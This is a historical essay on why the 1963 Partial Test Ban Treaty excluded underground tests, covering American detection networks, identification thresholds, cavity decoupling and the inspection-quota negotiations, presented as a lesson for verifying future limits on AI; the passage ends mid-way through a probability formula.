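# Why fast arms control agreements limited themselves to what national technical means could verify

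## The 1963 agreements and what national technical means are

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union settled its text in ten days of talks in Moscow, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. It does not prohibit underground tests. From a distance, an underground explosion can look like an earthquake, and American officials maintained that only on-site inspectors could tell the two apart. Soviet leaders refused to admit them. Testing moved underground and, as Kimball and Boese note in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, continued there for three more decades.

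People who work on limits for artificial intelligence (AI) have returned to this history. A government that wanted to hold a rival to a cap on, say, the largest computations that produce AI models would need to know how much it could learn from outside the rival's territory and how much it could see only from inside. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on arms control and AI, recommends the test ban dispute as "required study" for anyone designing such limits. The lesson they should draw depends on why the treaty left out underground tests.

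### From the missile crisis to the treaty

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In messages exchanged as the crisis ended, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both wrote of renewed work on arms control, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of American records on disarmament from the Kennedy years.

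The first of the 1963 agreements set up the hotline, a direct telegraph link between the American and Soviet governments for use in emergencies. Delegates from the two countries signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and it entered into force the same day. Drafts for such a line had existed since 1954, according to PNND, an international network of legislators who work on nuclear disarmament, and the Cuban crisis finally led the two governments to agree on one.

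Ten days before that signature, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy had announced that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had agreed to hold high-level test ban talks in Moscow. His own officials expected little of them. A *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, published by the Office of the Historian, describes a planning meeting on 13 June at which Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, was not optimistic. Others at the meeting doubted that a partial ban would help keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. Kennedy's officials took the partial ban more seriously after 2 July, when Khrushchev offered a treaty limited to the atmosphere, outer space and the seas in a speech in East Berlin.

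Khrushchev presided over the opening session in Moscow on 15 July. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, then negotiated with Harriman and the British representative, Lord Hailsham, from 16 to 25 July. The *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963) records that the three men initialled the text on the final day. The delegations were small and had a Western draft from August 1962 to work from. The three foreign ministers signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August, the US Senate gave its consent by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and the treaty entered into force on 10 October.

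The treaty was negotiated in ten days, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, but work on a test ban had begun years earlier. The Soviet Union first proposed an end to nuclear tests in May 1955, as part of a wider disarmament plan, and the three powers negotiated in Geneva from late 1958 until early 1962 without reaching a treaty. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents with a history of the talks, reports that American officials suggested a ban that left out underground tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev rejected that idea out of hand until the late spring of 1963, so the quick agreement that summer followed a change in the Soviet answer to an old proposal. The Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* attributes much of the speed to the earlier years of negotiation, which had clarified each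 side's views and reduced the points in dispute.

### What the treaty bans and what it permits

The treaty text (1963), as reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, has five articles. Article I contains all the restrictions. Each party promises not to conduct or allow nuclear weapon tests, or "any other nuclear explosion", in the three environments anywhere under its control. The wider wording covers explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation, which a state might otherwise use as a cover for weapons tests. Each party also promises not to help anyone else carry out a banned explosion.

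Article I covers underground explosions under "any other environment," where it forbids only those that spread radioactive debris outside the territory of the state that set them off. A state may therefore conduct any number of underground tests, of any size, as long as the debris stays within its territory. The parties did not present this rule as permanent. The same paragraph leaves room for a later treaty banning all nuclear tests, including those underground, and the preamble commits the parties to continue negotiating for one.

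The debris rule makes the treaty's motive hard to determine, because debris that drifts across a border is both the fallout that had alarmed the public for a decade and physical evidence that another country can collect from the air. The preamble mentions the wish to end the contamination of the human environment but not ease of monitoring, so a reader with only the text could reasonably conclude that the drafters set the treaty's limits to address fallout.

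The remaining four articles cover amendment, signature and ratification, duration and withdrawal, and the deposit of the text, and none concerns verification. The treaty creates no inspectorate or monitoring organisation, and it does not require parties to exchange data or answer questions about a suspicious event. In his television address of 26 July, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy presented the absence of control posts, on-site inspection and an international body as a feature of the agreement. A party that believes another has cheated can protest through ordinary diplomacy, or it can withdraw under Article IV on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

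### Verification and its instruments

Verification is the process by which one party judges whether another is keeping an agreement. In an article on a later treaty, the American physicist Richard Garwin and the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev wrote that compliance is verified when one can reliably detect noncompliance. Their definition does not specify how reliable detection must be. Instruments have measurable limits, but Daley argues that how much remaining doubt a government should accept is a political decision, and that politicians made it in 1963 as they would have to make it for AI.

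Detection means noticing that an event has happened or that a facility exists, and identification means establishing what it is. A seismometer may detect a tremor somewhere in the Soviet Union without its operators being able to tell whether a bomb or an earthquake caused it. An official American statement from the Kennedy years, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, said that most seismic records could have come from either source. Its solution was to send a scientific team to the site to examine the rocks, measure radioactivity and drill holes until they knew which it was. Such a visit, by foreign or international inspectors to a place on the inspected state's territory, is called an on-site inspection.

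Tests in the air or under water were much easier to identify. Kennedy told his television audience that they produce "unmistakable signs", so an instrument that detected one would usually identify it too. Underground, an instrument could detect an explosion without being able to identify it, at least if the explosion was below a certain size.

National technical means are a state's own instruments for watching another state without entering it, such as satellites, seismometers and equipment for sampling the air. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes them as sovereign capabilities. Because they are sovereign, the state that owns them needs nobody's permission to use them and decides how much of what it learns to share. The drawback is that other countries have to take its word for the results or build instruments of their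 own. A recording station that the watched country agrees to host on its own soil does not count as national technical means, even if no foreigner ever visits it, because the host could have refused it.

The phrase "national technical means" is newer than the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Soviet negotiators had spoken of "national means" since late 1961, and Khrushchev used "national means of control" in Moscow in July 1963. American officials were still discussing "national means of verification" in 1969. "National technical means" entered treaty language only in May 1972, with the two agreements known as SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. These were the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, on defences against missiles, and an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* calls the phrase a euphemism for each side's technical intelligence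 systems, above all for reconnaissance satellites that neither government discussed in public.

The new wording also brought new obligations. Under Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's text (1972), each party uses the national technical means at its disposal to verify compliance, and may not interfere with the other's instruments or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. Article V of the Interim Agreement, in a copy from the Aerospace Corporation (2021), opens with the same wording. The parties to the 1963 treaty had made no such promises. NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT)* applies the vocabulary of 1972 to an unwritten understanding when it states that each party may check the others by its own national technical means. The 1963 treaty may have lacked these obligations partly because it was open to every state, and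 not only because it came earlier. In the 33 treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined, all ten clauses against interference with national technical means are in agreements between two parties.

### The claim and its two readings

Kennedy sent the treaty to the Senate on 8 August 1963. In his covering letter, *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), he wrote, "Essentially it prohibits only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police." He had used almost the same words on television two weeks earlier. His words are the clearest contemporary support for a broader claim that others have since made, that when rival states reach an arms control agreement quickly, they restrict only what each can check by its own national technical means.

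The word "police" suggests a stricter standard than Kennedy set. In the same message, he allowed for "illegal tests which might escape detection" and argued that no gain from them could cancel the American ability to deter or survive an attack. He added that a government tempted to cheat could never be certain of going unnoticed, and would run a substantial risk with any test large enough to matter. He was asking senators to accept a ban under which cheating would be dangerous and of little benefit, without claiming that American instruments would catch every explosion.

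The pattern extended beyond Kennedy. A secret American study from the SALT period, which the National Reconnaissance Office (2025) has since declassified, warned that negotiators "are tempted to establish treaty constraints which are verifiable, even though less important" than other factors affecting strategic stability. The warning concerned the office's own work, since it runs the country's reconnaissance satellites.

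The claim combines two explanations that are easy to confuse in the events of 1963. The first is that leaders were in a hurry. After a frightening crisis, they wanted a result while the mood lasted, so their negotiators dealt with the part of the problem that needed no inspections and left the rest for later. The second is that the Soviet government would not allow inspectors on its territory, so anything that only inspectors could verify had to be left out, however long the talks went on.

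Writers on AI tend to assume that the Soviets refused inspection. *Proving the Negative* observes that the treaty excluded the one category of test that required intrusive verification. The policy paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that Soviet objections to inspection held up arms control during the Cold War and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on national technical means instead. The record of the first Moscow meeting supports this view. In *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Harriman reported that Khrushchev ruled out even a single inspection and remarked that a ban in three environments involved none. Soviet resistance to inspection also predated the hurry to reach an agreement. In July 1962, three months before the Cuban crisis, the departing American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, predicted that Khrushchev would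 agree to one or two inspections a year at most "and probably none", according to an *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian.

Haste may still have played a part. Khrushchev had for a time been willing to allow two or three inspections a year, and he withdrew the offer only on 15 July. A second *Editorial Note* quotes Harriman's cable that there was "obviously no use arguing" the point, and the talks moved on that same afternoon. Perhaps a patient negotiator could have recovered the offer and built on it, though more than three years of fairly patient negotiation in Geneva had not produced a treaty. The usual story may also reverse cause and effect, and the talks may have taken only ten days because the hardest issue had already been dropped.

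The two explanations imply different things about other agreements. If agreements are limited because they are negotiated quickly, slower negotiations should reach further, and a hurried treaty should be narrow even between governments that accept inspectors. If they are limited because governments refuse inspection, a quick agreement can include inspection wherever the parties will tolerate it, and extra years of negotiation gain nothing where they will not. Under the first explanation, governments could sign a modest AI agreement after a scare and expect to widen it with time and effort. Under the second, if a state keeps its data centres closed to foreigners, its rivals are left with only those restrictions they can check from outside.

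## What American instruments could detect in 1963

Kennedy's assurance that the United States could police the test ban rested mainly on the Atomic Energy Detection System (AEDS), the American network for detecting foreign nuclear tests. The Air Force set up an office in August 1948 to run the network. A year later the office detected the first Soviet test from radioactive debris, which aircraft had filtered from the air and the Navy had found in rainwater. As William Burr recounts in *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System*, the Air Force did not admit to operating the network until 1975. Soviet officials had known about it since 1949 through Kim Philby, their agent in the British embassy in Washington.

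The network's operators had four methods, which differed greatly in how far they helped to identify an explosion as nuclear.

### How the instruments worked

Doyle Northrup, the technical director of the Air Force office, described the network in a report that accompanies *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (Lay, 1958), a set of papers for President Eisenhower's National Security Council. The first of its four methods detected the pressure wave from an explosion in the atmosphere. The slowest vibrations in this wave, far too low for people to hear, travel for thousands of kilometres. Ten stations around the Soviet Union recorded them. Each station had four microphones at the corners of a square six to ten miles across, and the order in which the wave reached them gave its direction. Bearings from two stations located the explosion to within about 100 miles. Wind caused serious noise, so engineers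 connected each microphone to a 1,000-foot pipe with an opening every five feet, which averaged out local gusts. In good conditions, operators could detect a change of about a ten-millionth of normal air pressure.

Northrup estimated that such a station could reliably detect a 40-kiloton explosion from 2,500 nautical miles (about 4,600 km) away. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield, or explosive energy, of about 15 kilotons.) But sound alone could not establish that an explosion was nuclear. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account written for the CIA of the 1958 Geneva talks between Eastern and Western experts, Herbert Scoville noted that meteor falls, volcanic eruptions and undersea disturbances could produce similar signals.

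Seismometers record waves that travel through the earth. The Air Force office ran eight seismic stations and Britain ran a ninth. Each station had four seismometers on concrete piers, set along a two-mile line where the ground allowed. Analysts added the four recordings together. A wave from a distant explosion comes up from below almost vertically and reaches all four instruments at nearly the same moment, so the recordings reinforce one another. Local noise travels sideways and reaches them at different times, so it partly cancels. The signal-to-noise ratio increases with the square root of the number of instruments, so using four doubles it. Operators could detect ground movements of one or two millionths of a millimetre. Explosions in the air shake the ground only weakly, so the method was of little use for detecting them unless they exceeded about 100 kilotons.

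A nuclear explosion also emits gamma rays, which produce a brief radio pulse in the surrounding air. Eight more stations timed such pulses to within a twentieth of a second and found their direction to within three degrees. Lightning produces very similar pulses, and the stations recorded millions of them, so analysts searched the film only after they had an approximate time from another method. According to Scoville, they had trouble telling a bomb from lightning beyond 1,000 km, and a tester might suppress the pulse altogether by shielding the bomb. When analysts found the pulse, it gave them the exact moment of the explosion. A seismic record gave the moment the shock wave struck the ground, and they could calculate the height of the burst from the interval.

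Only radioactive debris proved that an explosion was nuclear. Splitting atoms produces substances that earthquakes, volcanoes and lightning do not, and some decay so quickly that their presence dates the explosion. Molybdenum-99, for example, loses half its radioactivity in under three days. American aircraft based in Japan and Alaska flew daily through air masses leaving the Soviet Union and drew the air through paper filters. Chemists could work out a good deal about how the bomb was built by analysing the filters.

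Detecting a nuclear explosion by collecting its debris with aircraft took days and gave only a rough location. The aircraft also had to fly at the right height. After the United States exploded a 3-kiloton device at 37,000 feet, aircraft at 10,000 and 20,000 feet found nothing, while others picked up its debris at 40,000 feet over Washington.

By early 1958 the office had identified 48 Soviet tests, usually by combining methods. It found five from debris alone. Another four left no debris that the aircraft could collect, so the analysts relied on sound, and in two of those cases on seismic records as well. Without physical proof, the analysts were still willing to identify a test, but a government would have had a weaker case for accusing another in public.

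### What the network could identify, by place and height

In March 1961 a panel of scientists chaired by James Fisk reviewed the network for the new Kennedy administration. *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* gave a 60 to 90 per cent probability of detecting and identifying a test of 5 kilotons or more below 10 km over the Soviet Union or China. Between 10 and 30 km, aircraft might be unable to collect the debris. Above 30 to 50 km the network had essentially no capability, and it would have missed even a megaton explosion (1,000 kilotons) at extreme altitude.

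The network was also weak far from the Soviet Union, because the Air Force had built it to watch Soviet territory. The Fisk panel thought it might miss atmospheric tests of a few hundred kilotons or more in remote areas. According to Northrup's report in the papers that Lay circulated, American instruments had already missed six of twelve British tests in Australia, even though British officials had told the Americans when and where to expect them.

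The panel compared the AEDS with an international network that American negotiators had proposed, with about 170 stations, 21 of them on Soviet soil. For tests in the air over the Soviet Union, it expected the international network to perform only about as well as the AEDS already did from outside. The comparison somewhat favors the AEDS, because planners had chosen the Soviet sites to suit seismometers, and many were poorly suited to detecting sound. Still, access to Soviet territory on the terms then under discussion would have done little to improve American detection of tests in the lower atmosphere. Access mattered much more for underground tests, because seismologists needed stations close to an event to identify it.

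In August 1963, while the Senate was considering the treaty, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric sent newer figures to Richard Russell, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, in a top secret annex to *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Gilpatric)*. At altitudes below 10 km, the network could identify a 5-kiloton test over the Soviet Union or China with the same 60 to 90 per cent probability as in 1961. In the least favourable remote areas, a test had to reach 200 to 500 kilotons, or roughly 13 to 33 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

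The table sent with the letter survives as the State Department's *Programmed and Augmented Capabilities of AEDS to Detect and Identify Nuclear Tests* (1963). Its "programmed" figures describe the network that officials expected to have by June 1964, the end of the fiscal year. The "augmented" figures assume ground-based improvements that the administration was still considering. The yields below are in kilotons and correspond to a 60 to 90 per cent probability of detecting and identifying the test.

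| Altitude of test (km) | USSR and China, programmed | USSR and China, augmented | Remote areas, programmed | Remote areas, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 5 | 5 | 200–500 | 40 |
| 10–20 | 5–100 | 5–10 | 200 to thousands | 40 |
| 20–50 | 5–50 | 5–10 | 200 to thousands | 20–40 |
| 50–100 | about 10 | 5 | 100–1,000 | 20 |
| 100–1,000 | 2 | 2 | 100–1,000 | 20 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 5–100 | 5 | 100–1,000 | 20 |
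| 10,000–100,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100,000–300,000 | 1–10 | 1–5 | 1–10 | 1–5 |
| 300,000–1,000,000 | 10–100 | 10 | 10–100 | 10 |

For the lower atmosphere over the Soviet Union, the figures had hardly changed in five years. Northrup had given the same probability for tests of 5 to 10 kilotons in 1958. American instruments could therefore have supported a ban on ordinary atmospheric tests about as well in 1961 as in 1963, so progress in detection does little to explain the treaty's timing. The improvement since 1961 was at high altitude and in space, and much of it depended on equipment still on order. Expectations for remote areas had fallen. The Fisk panel had expected the network to identify tests of about 20 kilotons there by 1965, but Gilpatric's table gave 40 kilotons for the lower atmosphere even with the proposed improvements.

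The network was expected to detect explosions tens of thousands of kilometres out in space better than explosions a few kilometres above the southern oceans, because of the X-rays that a bomb emits. In *Detection of High Altitude Explosions By Observation of Air Fluorescence*, T. M. Donahue explains that a fireball in space is so hot that most of the energy it radiates is X-rays. When the X-rays reach the upper atmosphere, they make the air glow, and instruments on the ground can record the glow. A distant explosion also lights up a large part of the Earth at once, which probably explains why the table gives the same figures for both regions beyond 10,000 km.

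### Probable identification and probable escape

Gilpatric cautioned Russell that none of these figures marked a sharp limit, because the probability of identifying a test rises gradually with its yield. He used "threshold of identification" for the yield at which the United States would identify a test with high probability, such as three chances in four. A violator who wanted three chances in four of escaping identification would have to test at a substantially lower yield, which Gilpatric called the "threshold of evasion."

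Northrup's 1958 estimates indicate roughly how far apart these two thresholds were. For atmospheric tests over the Soviet Union, he put the chance of detection and identification at 60 to 90 per cent between 5 and 10 kilotons, at 30 to 60 per cent between 3 and 5, and at no more than 30 per cent below 3. By Gilpatric's definitions, the threshold of identification lay between 5 and 10 kilotons and the threshold of evasion below 3. At yields in between, neither government could have been confident whether a test would be detected and identified.

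The threshold of identification matters to a government trying to prove a violation, but one considering cheating has to think about the threshold of evasion and about repetition, since developing a weapon usually takes a series of tests. If each test independently has a one-in-four chance of escaping, the chance that three tests all escape is one in 64. Gilpatric did not claim that a three-in-four chance of getting caught would deter the Soviet Union, a claim that would have required a separate judgment about what its leaders stood to gain and risk by cheating. The Fisk panel pointed out that Soviet leaders would have to decide without knowing how much American intelligence could discover, and expected them to overestimate it.

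### Underground: detection without identification

An explosion sealed in rock sends no debris or radio pulse into the air and little or no sound, leaving only seismic waves to detect. In September 1957, American scientists set off a 1.7-kiloton test called Rainier inside a mesa in Nevada, 800 feet from the nearest ground surface. Harold Brown and Hans Bethe analysed the results in another of the papers that Lay circulated. They found no radioactivity above ground, and most observers two and a half miles away had felt no shock. Drilling later found the solid radioactive products in a shell of rock with a radius of only 55 feet.

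According to Gilpatric, the network could detect underground explosions in the Soviet Union in 1963 down to about 1 kiloton in hard rock such as granite. The threshold rose to between 10 and 20 kilotons in dry alluvium, because this loose sediment transmits less of the energy as seismic waves. Analysts could locate an explosion to within 5 to 50 km.

American seismometers often could not distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. The best clue was the direction of the first ground movement. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so every seismometer around it first records a push. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, so seismometers in some directions first record a push and those in others a pull. A clear initial pull therefore shows that the event was an earthquake, but a set of pushes is inconclusive, because all the stations may lie in directions where an earthquake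 pushed. With small events, background noise hides the first movement, and Northrup doubted that the clue would be much use at long range below 5 kilotons. Very deep events also had to be earthquakes, but most earthquakes are too shallow to be identified this way.

Analysts could thus identify some events as earthquakes, but the Fisk panel wrote that there was "no known way" to identify an underground nuclear explosion by its seismic signals alone. Some events therefore remained unexplained each year. In 1958 Northrup estimated that the Soviet Union had about 140 earthquakes a year at least as strong as a 10-kiloton underground explosion. Analysts could identify about half of them, leaving some 70 that might have been either earthquakes or explosions. The argument over how many inspections to allow each year grew out of such estimates.

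Estimates of how many Soviet earthquakes resembled small explosions were unreliable. After more underground tests in late 1958, the Air Force office raised its estimate considerably. Burr and Montford report that the new figures were much too high, that Soviet officials rightly challenged them, and that secrecy kept American scientists from finding the error for several years. Part of the American case for inspectors therefore rested on a mistake, but even a correct count would have left some events that nobody could identify from a distance.

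### Muffling a test in a large cavity

A violator might also make an underground test look smaller than it was by setting off the bomb in a large hole, a method seismologists call decoupling. When a bomb explodes with rock packed tightly around it, the nearest rock melts and cracks, and this damaged zone pushes outward, sending strong seismic waves into the ground beyond. In the middle of a large hole, the bomb's energy spreads through the whole space before it reaches the walls, so the pressure on them is far lower. As long as that pressure stays below the rock's elastic limit, beyond which rock deforms permanently, the walls flex and spring back, and the waves that travel outward are much weaker.

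Estimates of how much testers could muffle an explosion grew quickly. In 1958 Edward Teller, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and a prominent opponent of a test ban, suggested that testers might cut the energy passing into the ground to a third or even a tenth. Brown and Bethe also thought a factor of ten possible that year. By 1960 the estimate had risen to a factor of 300. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* sets out the calculation behind that figure, which compared a 1.7-kiloton explosion in a salt cavity with the recorded signal from the Rainier test in volcanic rock. For two explosions of equal size in the same salt, one in a cavity and one packed tightly, the theory predicted a factor of only 132.

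Scientists tested the theory by setting off pairs of chemical explosions in a salt mine near Winnfield, Louisiana. The final report, *Project Cowboy*, lists charges of 20 pounds to a ton and cavities with radii of 6 and 15 feet. A RAND Corporation memorandum, *Concealment of Underground Explosions* (1960), concluded that the results confirmed the principle and kept 300 as the best estimate. Its most surprising finding was that a cavity too small for full muffling still worked fairly well, because the effect weakened only gradually as the cavity got smaller. The proposed international network might therefore fail to detect a 20-kiloton bomb exploded in a cavity no bigger than some that already existed.

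With a factor of 300, a 300-kiloton test would look like a 1-kiloton one. The Fisk panel used this factor in its tables, which raised detection limits from around 1 kiloton to several hundred. It noted in a footnote that it had done so "without regard to feasibility and cost" of the cavity. When it did consider feasibility, it found that existing holes could fully muffle only about 3 kilotons. The panel thought a hole 750 feet across could be built in salt, enough for 90 kilotons, but was unsure about anything larger.

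It also analyzed a 50-kiloton test in a spherical hole 400 feet across and 2,000 feet down. The Soviet Union would have had to remove about 1.3 million cubic yards of material without attracting attention. The hole was too small for full muffling, so the muffling factor dropped to about 75. Construction and concealment would have taken two to five years, and each test would have cost roughly $7 million if three shared one hole. Muffling on this scale would have multiplied the cost of testing by three to five.

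Even at a factor of 75, though, a 50-kiloton test would have looked smaller than 1 kiloton, so American officials had reason to take the idea seriously. They had little evidence of how it would work at full scale, because nobody had yet tried it with a nuclear explosion and the largest charge in Louisiana had been about 1/1,700 the size of Rainier. Both governments later held nuclear trials in salt, the Americans in Mississippi in 1964 and 1966 and the Soviets at Azgir in 1971 and 1976, as *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* describes.

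### Gaps in the environments that the treaty covered

The treaty left out underground tests, which American instruments were worst at detecting, but the instruments did not fully cover the other three environments either. The smallest underwater explosion the network could detect was about half a kiloton in seas next to the Soviet Union and China, and as much as 10 kilotons in more distant oceans. Northrup thought analysts could probably tell a large underwater explosion from an earthquake. They needed radioactive debris from the water to identify it as nuclear, and in August 1963 Gilpatric was still describing water sampling as something the network could add. The evidence of a test at sea was therefore less certain than the "unmistakable signs" Kennedy had described to the public.

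The largest gap in detection was the atmosphere over remote areas. To test there, the Soviets would have had to send ships and supplies beyond the protection of their internal security, and the Fisk panel thought American intelligence would probably notice the preparations. Northrup had warned in 1958 that a Soviet submarine might carry a bomb to the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested its own, and explode it there so that Moscow could accuse Washington of cheating. The Americans would detect the explosion and could show that it was nuclear, but they would find it extremely difficult to prove scientifically whose it was.

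Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told senators that a megaton test in space would have to be more than 20 million miles from Earth to have a good chance of escaping detection by ground instruments, according to Papers Past's *Satellites To Detect Tests In Space*, an October 1963 newspaper report. The Fisk panel had estimated that preparing a much closer test, one to ten million kilometres from Earth, would cost about $100 million, plus at least $10 million for each additional launch.

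Satellites would make even that harder, but none were in place when the treaty was signed in August. Gilpatric wrote later that month that the administration had made no decision about a satellite system, and he did not account for one in his table. The first two Vela satellites went up on 16 October, six days after the treaty entered into force. They carried detectors for X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons, and orbited on opposite sides of the Earth at about 60,000 miles. Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023) describes their main purpose as finding out whether satellites could detect nuclear explosions in space. The fourth pair, which the Air Force launched in April 1967, was the first with optical and radio-pulse sensors that could detect explosions deep in the atmosphere. Until then, the United States monitored the ban on atmospheric tests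 without help from Vela.

Kennedy's administration knew about these gaps and judged the risk far smaller than that of unlimited testing. Kennedy pointed out to the Senate that a country wishing to develop weapons could keep testing underground. The exemption for underground tests made the rest of the treaty easier to enforce because it gave the Soviet Union a legal alternative to an expensive and risky violation. According to Burr and Montford, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had opposed a comprehensive ban but accepted this treaty on conditions that included better national means of monitoring it. Kennedy promised the Senate that the government would expand and improve its detection facilities "as required" (American Presidency Project).

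Some senators disagreed. John Stennis, whose subcommittee had held a year of hearings on test bans, announced on 6 September that he would vote against the treaty because he considered its military risks unacceptable. His speech appears in the CIA's *Interim Report on Military and Technical Implications of the Partial Test Ban* (1963). He listed questions about what the United States would lose by giving up its own atmospheric tests, for example in developing missile defences, but none about undetected Soviet tests.

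### Detection after 1963

The government kept its promise to expand the network. Under Project Clear Sky, which began by early 1964, it placed air filters in American embassies, sometimes without telling the host governments. Sampling flights required more cooperation from other countries. After China's first nuclear test in October 1964, the United States asked Pakistan for standing permission to fly air-sampling missions from its bases. Burr cites a conversation in which President Ayub Khan refused, saying that Pakistan could not "afford to make any more enemies." In practice, national technical means often depended on the consent of the watched country's neighbours.

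By then satellite photography could also reveal preparations on the ground. Pictures of the Chinese test site helped Secretary of State Dean Rusk announce China's test several weeks before it happened. Predicting tests remained less reliable than detecting them. American intelligence failed to foresee India's tests in May 1998, although seismic stations recorded them.

The last Vela satellites stopped operating in 1984, and later satellites carried on their work. In 2003 Burr and Montford wrote that instruments could detect tests above 1 kiloton in any environment with "high probability," which for atmospheric tests in remote areas is at least two hundred times better than the 1963 figures. Cheryl Pellerin wrote in *Sensor network detects nuclear blasts worldwide*, a 2011 American military news article, that the network would detect a nuclear explosion anywhere on Earth at any time. Los Alamos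 National Laboratory, which builds some of the sensors, makes a similar claim. Both accounts come from institutions describing their own work, and neither gives a minimum yield. Specialists were still studying muffling decades after the treaty. A US Geological Survey study, *Geologic Constraints on Cavity Decoupling*, lists the countries that have dissolved large caverns out of salt and gives examples of the widest chambers engineers have built in hard rock.

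## Why underground tests were left out of the treaty

American seismologists could not tell what had caused some of the tremors they recorded in the Soviet Union each year. From 1958 to 1963, the American and Soviet governments argued over how many of the tremor sites foreign inspectors could visit. They never agreed, so the treaty left out underground tests.

### The Geneva experts' plan

Scientists from both blocs met at the Conference of Experts in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to design a monitoring system for a ban on all tests. The system's size depended largely on how difficult it was to identify underground explosions. According to Scoville, the scientists agreed that at least five stations had to receive a strong signal to identify an earthquake by its first movement. The Western scientists calculated that this would take about 650 stations for explosions as small as 1 kiloton.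 The Soviet side proposed 100. The Western delegation then suggested a system for explosions of 5 kilotons and above, which it thought would need 160 to 170 posts on land. The Soviet delegation estimated 130 but accepted the Western figure shortly before the conference closed. The system would have put 15 to 20 posts inside the Soviet Union, each with a staff of at least 30.

Even this network would have left 20 to 100 events a year of 5 kilotons or more unidentified, so the experts recommended inspecting those sites. Scoville also wanted inspectors to visit a random selection of smaller events, so that nobody could count on hiding a small test. Soviet delegates had put off any written commitment to inspection until late in the conference, and he considered their agreement perhaps the most important concession they made. He expected inspection to be difficult, because a team would have to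 look for recent shafts or traces of equipment and might have to drill many hundreds of feet to find proof.

Burr and Montford point out that the experts' report was unclear about who would work at the posts and how the monitoring organisation would decide to send a team. Diplomats took up both questions in Geneva that October. The Soviet Union at first demanded what amounted to a veto over inspections. After it dropped that demand, negotiators argued over how many inspections to allow.

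### From twenty inspections to seven

The standard American figure was 20 inspections a year, a fifth of the events that officials expected to remain unidentified, which implies about 100 such events. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) dates the first Soviet figure, three, to 26 July 1960. In May 1961 Kennedy's negotiator, Arthur Dean, offered to accept 12 inspections if instruments located no more than 60 Soviet tremors above a certain strength in a year, plus one for every five tremors beyond that, up to a maximum of 20. A few days later, in Vienna, Khrushchev told Kennedy that anything over three would be espionage. That November the Soviet Union proposed a treaty with no inspections.

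Better instruments did not necessarily reduce the need for inspectors. American and British specialists concluded in March 1962 that Western instruments were detecting about 125 shallow tremors a year in the Soviet Union. They predicted in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962) that the proposed Geneva network would detect about 1,000, because it would pick up much weaker ones. Unless identification also improved, analysts would have more events to explain.

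After the Cuban crisis, Khrushchev returned to the idea of inspections, and on 19 December 1962 he wrote to Kennedy offering two or three a year. He believed that Dean had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that the United States might accept between two and four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, answered that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, already down from an earlier 12 to 20. Khrushchev thought he had met the American figure, while Kennedy expected him to raise his own. In January Khrushchev replied that inspection was unnecessary and that he was offering it "solely for the purpose of removing the remaining differences." Washington was still worried about the misunderstanding in April, and in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* it told its ambassador to explain,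 if the matter came up, that the United States had never meant to suggest it would accept only two to four.

The Americans lowered their demand to seven inspections a year. An April 1963 newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past), described a Western idea of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. Burr and Montford write that Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five a year if the two sides could agree on how to carry them out. The Soviets stayed at two or three.

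The inspection procedures were themselves a serious obstacle. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records the terms that William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, presented to Soviet diplomats in January 1963. The United States and Britain would choose which Soviet events to inspect from those that met agreed criteria. A team would then search 700 to 800 square kilometres around each one, from low-flying aircraft and on the ground, drilling if necessary. Under one American proposal, half the team and its leader would be American or British, and the rest would come from countries allied to neither side. Soviet observers would be present. Seven searches a year would have covered only about one part in 4,000 of Soviet territory, but Soviet officials would have had little say in where they took place.

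### What three or seven inspections could catch

Suppose that N Soviet events remain unidentified in a year, that m of them are secret tests, and that inspectors visit k events chosen at random. The chance that they visit at least one test is

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

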